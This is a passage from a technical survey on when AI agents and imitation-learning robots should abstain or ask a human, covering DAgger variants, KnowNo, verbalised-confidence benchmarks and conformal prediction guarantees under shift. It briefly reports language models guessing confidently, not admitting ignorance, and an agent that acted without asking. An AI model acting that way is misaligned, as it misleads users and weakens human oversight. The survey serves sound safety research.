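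Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated road with parked cars. The trained imitator had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold, compared with 7.5 when it started above. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre instead of 12.1. Doubt is therefore a useful guide to where this imitator drives badly, but even below the threshold it was far from safe. One reason may be that the threshold is an average of the doubt measured when people took over. Some takeovers happened at lower doubt, and an agent relying on the threshold alone would have kept driving. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger imitator never collided or left the road, while the ordinary DAgger imitator did each once, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too small to establish a difference.

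*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help when a situation is either novel or risky, and keeps the requests within a budget. Luijkx and colleagues class it among the methods that judge risk by estimating how well the task will turn out. The budget protects the human's time, but Luijkx and colleagues point out that the query rate is fixed regardless of how well the imitator is performing. If an administrator's company moved to a new host and half the situations became unfamiliar, an imitator with a fixed query rate would not ask about most of them.

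### Recent work with robots

When the system of Luijkx and colleagues asks its teacher for help, it states its plan: "I plan to do this, but I am uncertain". The teacher can approve the plan, show the right action, or point out that the plan would have been right for a different instruction. Approvals and rejections show how the agent's uncertainty relates to its mistakes, so the system can adjust its threshold for asking as it learns. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, sets its threshold with conformal prediction instead.

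The user of the system can choose a target for sensitivity, the share of would-be failures that trigger a question. The agent also asks at random in a fraction r of cases, whatever its doubt. If the threshold alone catches a share s of the failures, the total sensitivity is

s + r · (1 − s).

In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the target was 90% and r was 20%, so the threshold had to catch 87.5%. In a separate handwritten-digit test, the system stayed close to all nine targets that Luijkx and colleagues tried, from 10% to 90%. On four packing and sorting tasks, the robot arm did as well as or better than arms trained with SafeDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. Much of that gain came from turning the teacher's feedback into extra training examples, so the result is weaker evidence for the doubt signal.

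Random questions are one of the few defences against a blind spot that all the members of an ensemble share, because they don't depend on the uncertainty signal. But they are slow to catch rare mistakes. Suppose an agent confidently makes one ruinous mistake in every 100,000 commands. If it asks the administrator about a random 20% of commands, the administrator would catch one mistake in every 500,000 commands on average, and the other four would go through.

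Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, rely on distance from the training data. They take a robot policy's own vision network, which turns each camera image into a list z of 512 numbers, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists over the demonstrations. A new view then gets the score

exp(−½ · (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

This is a form of the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the demonstrations varied little in that direction. Multiplying the score by a measure of how clearly the robot can see its target gives a map of the region where the policy should work. A controller changes the robot's movement near the edge of this region just enough to keep it inside, without asking anyone.

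The controller raised success rates in every setting. In simulation, one policy improved from 91–93% to 100% on an uncluttered lifting task, and from 48–52% to 78–80% with a similar-looking object nearby. On a real robot arm that sorted candy on an uncluttered table, two policies improved from 55–70% to 84–87%, so roughly one in seven attempts still failed. Ahmed and colleagues call the property they aim for an execution guarantee, but it means only that a policy will do as well as it can.

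Distances are also hard to interpret with so many features. The squared Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the demonstrations, equals the number of features, here 512. The formula as written would therefore give an ordinary training image a score of about 10⁻¹¹¹, so a usable version has to rescale it. The choice of features matters even more. If the features of a command line don't include the access token's permissions, a deletion with a dangerously powerful token is at zero distance from a harmless deletion in the recordings.

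### How careful was the human?

Most of these signals measure how little the agent knows, but a demonstrator's behaviour may also show how much is at stake. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) starts from a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from what they do. People walk around both puddles and cliffs, so their route alone doesn't show which is worse. But they slow down and take more care near a cliff.

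The test used a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. On each move the player chose a direction and a level of care c. The piece went in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each extra level of care carried the same penalty, k. In a simplified case where any slip causes a loss L, raising care from c − 1 to c avoids an expected loss of L/2^c, which is worthwhile if it exceeds k. A sensible player who stops at level c therefore reveals that L is between k · 2^c and k · 2^(c+1). For a player who stops at level 10, L is between 1,024 and 2,048 times k.

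Given 10,000 simulated runs, a standard method without levels of care located the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off. With 14 levels of care to observe, 100 runs by a perfect simulated player were enough to recover the size of the penalty. Ten runs by a human, one of the two authors, gave noisier estimates that still showed the penalty to be severe.

A natural extension of Hanslope and Aitchison's work would be to use the human's level of care to decide when an agent should abstain. If the administrator always spends several minutes checking before a certain command, the imitator could apply a stricter threshold to that command. This would answer part of the objection that someone must write down how bad each mistake is before an agent can weigh them. In the grid, though, the player stated the level of care, while at a keyboard the agent would have to infer it from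 something like speed, which also varies with tiredness and interruptions. The recordings also contain no signs of care about dangers the administrator never encountered.

### Language models that should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models recognise questions they should not answer definitively. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through problems in steps, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, where this training otherwise helps most.

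The failure may lie partly in expressing doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but often don't refuse to answer when it isn't. Reading that information from inside the network might therefore work better than waiting for the model to object. When an agent fails to ask, as at PocketOS, its internal state may still have contained signs of doubt.

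These results apply only partly to imitation. A model can detect a false premise by reading the question carefully. But the question of what the administrator would do on an unfamiliar system usually has a definite answer, and the wording of the task may not show that the agent lacks the recordings it needs to know that answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the problem on scoring. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Suppose a test also took off k points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right would gain from answering only if

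p − k · (1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

If a test takes off no points for an error (k = 0), any guess is worthwhile. If it takes off nine points (k = 9), the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. To match a limit of one mistake in a million, the test would have to take off about a million points for each error.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, and doubt that adding more tests for false statements would be enough. By that argument, a benchmark such as *AbstentionBench* can measure the problem but won't remove the incentive to guess as long as developers compete on other scores. Better scoring would reward a model for abstaining when its guess is likely to be wrong, but it would still be insufficient for agents because the model can learn when to abstain only from the kinds of question in the tests.

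Later training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. The result covers only one older model and one kind of question. But a language model most resembles an imitator at the pretraining stage, so the finding suggests that a probability threshold tested then may no longer be valid for the finished agent.

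### Confidence in the agent's own words

Many companies that use agents have no access to the model's internal probabilities, so they ask the agent to state how confident it is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for 16 agent systems. Each agent answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each question, it looked up the evidence, applied a clinical standard and gave a verdict with a percentage confidence. A rule then accepted the verdict if the confidence was above a threshold and otherwise sent it to a human reviewer.

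The usual measure of such a signal is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 16 systems ranged from 0.563 to 0.711. The table shows some of them, with the share of cases humans had to review for the agent and reviewers together to get 76% of verdicts right.

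| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy on its most confident half | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 0.640 | 81.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7% | 0.619 | 79.3% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |
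| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its uncertainty signal. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12, and Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best AUROC with one of the lowest accuracies. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to reach the target. The review figures assume that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, a rate Chatrath and colleagues did not measure.

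Even the best results are poor for a safeguard. An agent that handed over half its cases would still be wrong on at least 16% of the rest. No system reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept, at any threshold. Clinicians might disagree about some of these cases, and no confidence signal could remove the resulting errors. But an agent that deletes data needs an error rate thousands of times lower, and stated confidence doesn't sort cases nearly well enough to achieve that.

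Some agents also report only a few distinct confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five across all its cases, and the Gemini models reported 100% on up to 73% of theirs. No threshold can separate right verdicts from wrong ones when both have the same stated confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a human. Thresholds that seemed adequate on one half of the cases also tended to fail on the second half. Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds passed a statistical check on the second half, compared with 95% when Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target.

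The 16 systems do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and newer models may be better at ranking their own work. The test was also easier than an administrator's job in one respect, because each agent stated its confidence after it had finished. That is early enough for a report that someone can still reject, but an agent that runs commands has to state its confidence before each command it can't reverse.

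## What does conformal prediction guarantee about an agent's actions?

Every uncertainty signal needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on one batch of cases can fail on the next. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, chooses the threshold so that a stated error rate holds regardless of how good the signal is. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The guarantee is about coverage, the probability that this set contains the right answer.

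### From scores to a set of commands

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which keeps some recorded cases out of training and uses them to set a cut-off. These held-out cases are the calibration set. Suppose the administrator's company sets aside n = 199 recorded situations and accepts a miss rate α of 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each held-out situation x, compute a score that is high when the right answer surprised the model. A simple choice is 1 − π(b|x), where b is the command the administrator typed.
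2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the cut-off is the 190th smallest score.
4. In a new situation, put every command whose score is no higher than the cut-off into the prediction set.

If the 190th score is 0.7, for example, the set contains every command to which the policy assigns a probability of at least 30%. At least 95% of the time, the set will include the command the administrator would type.

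The proof requires only exchangeability, the assumption that the 199 held-out cases and the new one could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. The score of the administrator's command in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores. The set omits that command only if the score is higher than the 190th smallest of the other 199, which puts it at rank 191 or above. The chance of this is 10 in 200, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

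This argument uses the order of the scores and nothing else about the network. The guarantee therefore holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates stress in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), but a bad model produces larger sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies the method to a robot, notes that poor scores produce sets so large that the robot asks for help too often.

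Calibrating an imitator requires no labeling, because the right answer in each calibration case is whatever the demonstrator did. But the cases have to be new to the policy. It has already fitted its training recordings, so scores computed on them would be too low.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one and keeps using it. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the true coverage for one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 190 and 10. Its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. About 4% of calibration sets this size would give the agent a true coverage below 92%.

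### A robot that acts when one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, which uses a rule to turn a set of possible commands into a decision. If the set contains one command, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the options to a person and asks them to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, it should ask which one.

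The language model proposes four next steps with different meanings, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the scores come from the probabilities it gives the five answer letters. This avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and made the cut-off slightly stricter than the basic formula requires, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would give the promised success rate.

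The tests of KnowNo used two real robots. One sorted toy food to match a person's preferences, given only partial information about them, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target success | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
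| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met their targets, but only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded, because a robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot carries out the plan successfully and that the person always answers correctly. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, matched KnowNo's planning success in the kitchen but asked for help in 81% of trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, the right plan still appeared 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%.

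These models are now several generations old, and KnowNo's lasting contribution is its method for tasks with many steps. A robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. They define the task's confidence as the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, and calibration sets a cut-off for that number. The lowest probability passes the cut-off exactly when every step's probability does, so the robot can apply the same cut-off one step at a time without knowing what comes next. With a target of 75%, the chance that the right option falls below the cut-off at one or more steps of the task is at most 25%.

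The calibration tasks contain only situations that follow from right actions, which is enough because the robot encounters no other situations until its first mistake. But the lowest probability that the model assigns to a right action will usually be lower in a long task than in a short one. For an administrator's job of 1,000 commands, the cut-off would have to be low enough to include options with very low probability, so the agent would be more likely to ask at each step.

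Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or to calibrate the robot's actions instead of its plans. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes several such efforts. Introspective Planning improves the language model's reasoning before calibration, another method trains the model to produce smaller sets, and a third extends the approach to teams of robots. The paper's own method runs complete tasks with different thresholds for asking and counts how many succeed. The results include failures caused by a slightly doubtful movement earlier in the task.

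An agent that acts only when the set contains a single option will also go back to asking needlessly every night about old log files, since the set will contain both compressing and archiving. KnowNo has an extension for tasks with several acceptable answers, which requires the set to contain at least one of them. But someone then has to mark all the acceptable answers in the calibration cases, so the free labels are no longer enough.

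### The error rate among the agent's own actions

KnowNo's guarantee covers all tasks, including those where a person helped. For the agent's unaided actions, it limits only the probability that the agent acts alone and is wrong. Dividing by the acting rate gives the share of its own actions that may be wrong:

P(wrong | acts) = P(acts and wrong) / P(acts) ≤ α / acting rate.

If the permitted failure rate α is 5% and the agent acts alone in 20% of situations, up to a quarter of its unaided actions may be wrong. In the kitchen test, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials with α set at 15%, so the bound allowed errors in up to 45% of its unaided plans. The actual rate must have been lower, because only 13% of all plans failed. A company would be mistaken to read "95% guaranteed" as the success rate of the commands its agent types without help, because the guarantee covers all situations together.

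*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two risks. Let L be the loss from acting, between 0 and 1, and let ψ be 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains. The marginal deployment risk is the expected value of L·ψ. The selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per action in a batch of cases. The marginal risk suits a fixed limit on total harm. Over 1,000 commands, a 5% limit on it allows an expected 50 wrong actions, whether the agent acts 1,000 times or 60.

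For each new case, Bai and Jin's method uses the calibration data to compute a number E, called an e-value. E is never negative, and the expected value of L·E is at most 1. A large e-value is evidence that acting is safe. If the system acts only when E is at least 1/α, then ψ is at most α·E, so the expected value of L·ψ is at most α. To limit the average loss per action, Bai and Jin take a whole batch of e-values at once and apply a procedure that limits false discoveries.

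That second guarantee is much more useful to a hospital that reviews 50 predictions each day than to an agent that decides on one command at a time. For a batch of one, the average loss per action is again L·ψ, so the two measures are identical and the protection is lost.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, bound the error rate among accepted answers directly, and their bound applies to one case at a time. They fix K thresholds in advance and compute an upper limit on the true error rate among the answers each threshold accepts, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. Each limit has a probability of at most δ/K of being below the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping its limit below the target. The chosen threshold meets the target with probability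 at least 1 − δ. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the target.

With 100 thresholds, a δ of 5% and a target error rate of 5%, a threshold that produced no errors would need about 149 accepted cases to qualify. An agent that acts in 20% of cases would need about 745 calibration cases to get that many. The theorem requires the thresholds to be fixed beforehand and each tested at δ/K, where K is the number of thresholds. The printed algorithm instead tests every observed score at the full δ, which the proof does not cover, so anyone using the method should follow the theorem.

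*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim, but its guarantee is less well supported. The method sets the acting rate with a conformal cut-off, then uses Bayes' rule to bound how often the accepted answers are right. That step needs the model's true accuracy, but the method uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set instead. If the model got 80 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could easily be 75%, and the bound would then be too high. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the accepted answers were right. This was better than the alternatives tested, but an agent with that record would get one command in four wrong.

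*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first rejects difficult cases, then gives prediction sets for the rest. Its guarantee applies only to the accepted cases, and it leaves the rejected ones to human review or a more specialised model.

### An average over situations

Even a bound on the agent's own actions is an average over many kinds of situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

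Ideally, coverage would be 95% in each situation separately. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about how the data are distributed. To achieve it, a method that predicts a number, such as a change in blood pressure, would need intervals of infinite expected length in almost every situation. If the method predicts a command instead, its prediction sets would have to include any given command at least 95% of the time, whatever the evidence.

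Situations rarely recur exactly. The calibration set may contain many similar situations, but the administrator might have a reason to behave differently in this one, and the data can't rule that out. The result doesn't apply to situations that do recur exactly, or when we assume that people behave similarly in similar situations. That assumption is often reasonable for imitators, but it is least safe where one small detail matters, such as the permissions of an access token.

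Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all situations. An easy way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below α·δ. Then, even if every miss falls within one such group, that group's miss rate is at most α. For groups as small as 1% of situations and a miss rate of 5%, overall coverage would have to be 99.95%, so the sets would be much larger and the agent would ask much more often. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

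Guarantees become practical again when someone specifies the groups in advance. For example, a company worried about deletions can calibrate separately on situations where the administrator deleted something. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) surveys many such compromises, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) extends group guarantees to language models that may decline to answer. The company still has to think of the dangerous group and have enough examples of it.

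For an agent, the most relevant group may be the situations in which it chooses a particular action, which differ from those in which the action was right. Calibrating on the administrator's deletions protects cases where deleting was correct, but the danger is that the agent deletes when the administrator would not have. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires a guarantee for each action taken. In its medical example, a policy can look safe on average because many low-risk treatments hide the failures of surgery.

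The method gives every outcome a utility u(a, y), which measures how good action a is if the right answer turns out to be y. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case utility across the prediction set. This also means the agent no longer has to ask about log files every night. If the set contains compressing and archiving, and either would be acceptable whichever the administrator had in mind, the agent can pick one. If the set contains deleting and keeping a volume, deleting could be ruinous, so the agent keeps the volume.

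The sets determine which actions the agent takes, and the actions determine which group each case belongs to, so changing a threshold changes the groups. Zhu and colleagues handle this by giving each action its own threshold and calibrating the thresholds jointly. In tests on two real datasets, one of them medical, their method missed less often within each action than standard conformal methods did. But the method requires a fixed, finite list of actions, and an agent at a command line can type almost anything. The company could group commands into a few types, such as reading, moving and deleting, but the guarantee for deletions would average over harmless and ruinous ones.

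### One in a million needs a million cases

The rank formula also limits how small a miss rate anyone can certify. The cut-off is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and a list of n scores has no rank above n. The smallest usable calibration set is therefore

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 calibration cases, 0.1% requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer cases, the procedure puts every option in the prediction set, and an agent that follows KnowNo's rule would then ask for help with every decision.

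Even a calibration set of 999,999 cases would probably give poor results. The cut-off would be the highest score in the set, which comes from the administrator's action that the model least expected. One typing error or strange night could raise the cut-off enough to admit so many options that the agent hardly ever acted alone. The miss rate would average one in a million across calibration sets, but about 37% of sets would give a higher rate, and about 5% would give more than three in a million. To be 95% sure of staying below one in a million, the company would again need about three million cases.

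Collecting a million calibration examples is more realistic for an agent that imitates humans than it would be elsewhere, because a large company's administrators might type a million commands in a few months, and each recorded command comes with the right answer. But the guarantee would still hold only on average over ordinary work. A guarantee for deletions alone would need a million recorded deletions.

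### From misses to losses

Coverage treats all misses alike, however much harm they do. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss rate with the expected value of a chosen loss. The system has a setting λ, where higher values mean more caution, and the loss must never rise as λ rises. It must also have a known maximum, B. If R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

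(n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. This bound holds because the cases are exchangeable and the term B/(n+1) assigns the unseen case the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and aimed to miss no more than 10% of the pixels belonging to growths in the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, they missed an average of 9.87%.

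Suppose a wrong deletion is again a loss of 1,000,000, and the company wants the expected loss from wrong actions to be at most 1 per command. Even if the agent made no mistakes in calibration, the company would need at least 999,999 cases to bring B/(n+1) down to 1. A miss rate of one in a million requires the same number of cases, because only the ratio of B to α matters.

If no calibration case contains a ruinous mistake, R(λ) carries no information about ruin, and all the protection against it comes from the assumed maximum harm, which someone has to choose. If the harm has no upper limit, no calibration set is large enough to provide the guarantee.

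Like Chow's rule, a limit on expected loss weighs a tiny chance of catastrophe against a certain small loss, and no finite number properly represents a catastrophe. The company could instead set the loss to 1 for any catastrophe and 0 for everything else, so that α directly limits the probability of catastrophe. But it would then have to know, for each calibration case, whether the agent's proposed command would have been catastrophic. The recordings show only what happened after the administrator's own command, so a person or a simulator would have to judge the agent's command whenever it differed.

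The condition that caution never increases the loss is easy to violate. Acting less often never raises the chance that an agent acts and is wrong, but it can raise the error rate among the actions the agent takes. If an agent takes ten actions and the only wrong one is the one it is most confident about, raising the confidence threshold until only that action remains increases the error rate from 10% to 100%. Stopping halfway through moving a database can also do more harm than finishing. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, their method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, the upper bound on the loss.

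One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the agent far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with gentler corrections. Correcting the average loss instead of each case separately adds less unnecessary caution, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of many cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one case barely changes the chosen setting. Losses that always fall with caution are automatically stable in this sense, and some others may be too.

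*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method by several of the same researchers, does not need the condition. For each possible setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and the setting passes if that hypothesis is rejected. The simplest way to allow for settings that pass by chance is again to divide δ among the settings. Another way, which doesn't require dividing δ, is to test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, such as from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes keeps the risk below α.

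This works for the error rate among the agent's own actions, and *Learn then Test* demonstrates it on ImageNet photographs with 5,000 calibration images, a target error rate of 15% and a δ of 10%. But the method is no easier to apply to a catastrophic loss, because its exact tests need a loss with a known maximum. Without a known maximum, it relies on an approximation based on the central limit theorem, which improves with more cases and is least accurate when almost all the expected loss comes from one very rare event.

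The same method can control two risks at once, which appears to suit an agent that should stop when its surroundings are unfamiliar. In one experiment, the system rejected an image if a detector classed it as unlike the training data, and otherwise gave a set of possible labels. The calibration limited wrongful rejections to 5% of familiar images, and label sets that omitted the correct label to 1% of accepted images. The detector flagged more than 99% of the images from a different collection, but that figure is a test result for one easily recognised kind of unfamiliar image. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar images of other kinds the detector would miss.

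## What is left of the guarantee when conditions change?

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the administrator's company moves to a new host, exchangeability fails, and the loss of coverage depends on how different the new conditions are. A common measure of that difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

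A miss is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance. At a distance of 0.1, a 5% miss rate can rise to at most 15%. Suppose the new host accounts for a tenth of the agent's work and looks nothing like the recordings. If every prediction set there is wrong, and this work replaces tasks on which the sets used to be right, the miss rate rises by the full ten percentage points.

The distance is added to the miss rate, so a small shift weakens strict guarantees the most. At a distance of 0.001, a miss rate of one in a million can become about one in 1,000. The company might not notice such a shift, since it could be just one new kind of situation that comes up once in 1,000 commands.

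A better bound holds when the administrator's behaviour stays the same and only the mix of situations changes. If no situation becomes more than twice as common, the miss rate at most doubles, so a rate of one in a million becomes at most two in a million. But if a situation never occurred before, the ratio of its new frequency to its old one is infinite, and the bound is useless.

### Reweighting the recordings

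The same ratio can also repair the guarantee. Covariate shift is a change in which situations occur, while the demonstrator's behaviour in each situation stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w(x), the probability of situation x under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. In a new situation x, calibration case i then counts for a share

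w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The new case also has a share, with w(x) as the numerator, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The method adds up the shares from the lowest score and sets the cut-off at the first calibration score where the total reaches at least 1 − α. With the true weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea to label shift, where how often each answer is right changes but the situations that call for it look the same as before.

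A mild shift does little harm. Suppose database work grows from 10% to 40% of the administrator's job, and the company has 1,000 calibration cases. Each database case gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 2/3. A standard rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of 500 cases. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if one simple variable drives the change, its frequencies before and after are enough to find the weights, so the company doesn't have to model whole screens.

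A severe shift costs far more. If ten of the 1,000 cases carry nearly all the weight, in equal parts, then a new situation of the same kind has a share of about 1/11. The calibration scores can therefore never add up to more than about 91%. For any miss rate below about 9%, the cut-off is infinite, the set contains every command, and an agent that acts only when one option remains has to ask. In a wholly new situation the new case has all the weight, so the agent must always abstain. That is the right behaviour, although the theorem itself excludes such situations. (Other methods offer guarantees for abstention under arbitrary shift.)

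The agent also has to know the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that a situation is new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. After they artificially shifted the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones, though the results varied more between random splits.

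In about 2% of cases in that experiment, one type of classifier set p, the probability that a situation was new, to 1, which made the weight infinite. To avoid numerical trouble, Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. This limit matters more for a safeguard than it did for wing noise, because those could be the situations in which an administrator's agent ought to stop, and the limit might let it act.

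### Trusting recent cases more

Weights based on situations can't help if the administrator changes. A new company policy might require archiving where the administrator used to delete, on screens that look the same as before. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for any kind of change. Their weights are fixed in advance, usually higher for recent cases, and coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most

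Σ_i w_i · d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i).

Here w_i is between 0 and 1, and d_i is the total variation distance between the full sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and nothing is lost. Setting every weight to 1 gives a bound on how much ordinary conformal prediction can lose.

The bound still holds if d_i compares only the scores, and this distance can be much smaller than the distance between the full cases. For example, if the company changes the colour of its terminal windows, every screen is new, but the distance between scores is zero as long as colour does not affect the policy.

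Discounting old cases also limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed. Suppose the cases are independent and conditions drift steadily, so that each case is at a distance ε from the one before. Let a case from k steps ago have weight ρ^k, with ρ slightly below 1. Barber and colleagues show that for independent cases d_i is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case, so the loss of coverage is at most 2ερ/(1 − ρ). But the new case's own share of the total weight is 1 − ρ, and no miss rate below that can be certified. Raising ρ lowers this share but increases the bound on lost coverage. With the best choice of ρ, the smallest miss rate that the bound can guarantee is about 2√(2ε).

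If conditions drift by one part in 10,000 per command, this comes to about 2.8%, which may be good enough for ordinary work. A guarantee of one in a million would require drift of no more than about one part in 8 trillion per command.

In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage remained close to it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless when the distances are large. Someone has to judge beforehand which cases still resemble the present. If they trust none of the cases, all the weights are zero, and the agent lists every command to keep its guarantee.

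### Correcting after each mistake

An agent that finds out when its sets were wrong can adjust without measuring the shift at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value α_t, which changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

The error err_t is 1 if the set at step t missed the right command and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to cancel one miss. Once α_t falls below 0, the set contains every command, so it must include the right one.

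This limit keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes over T steps then gives

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT),

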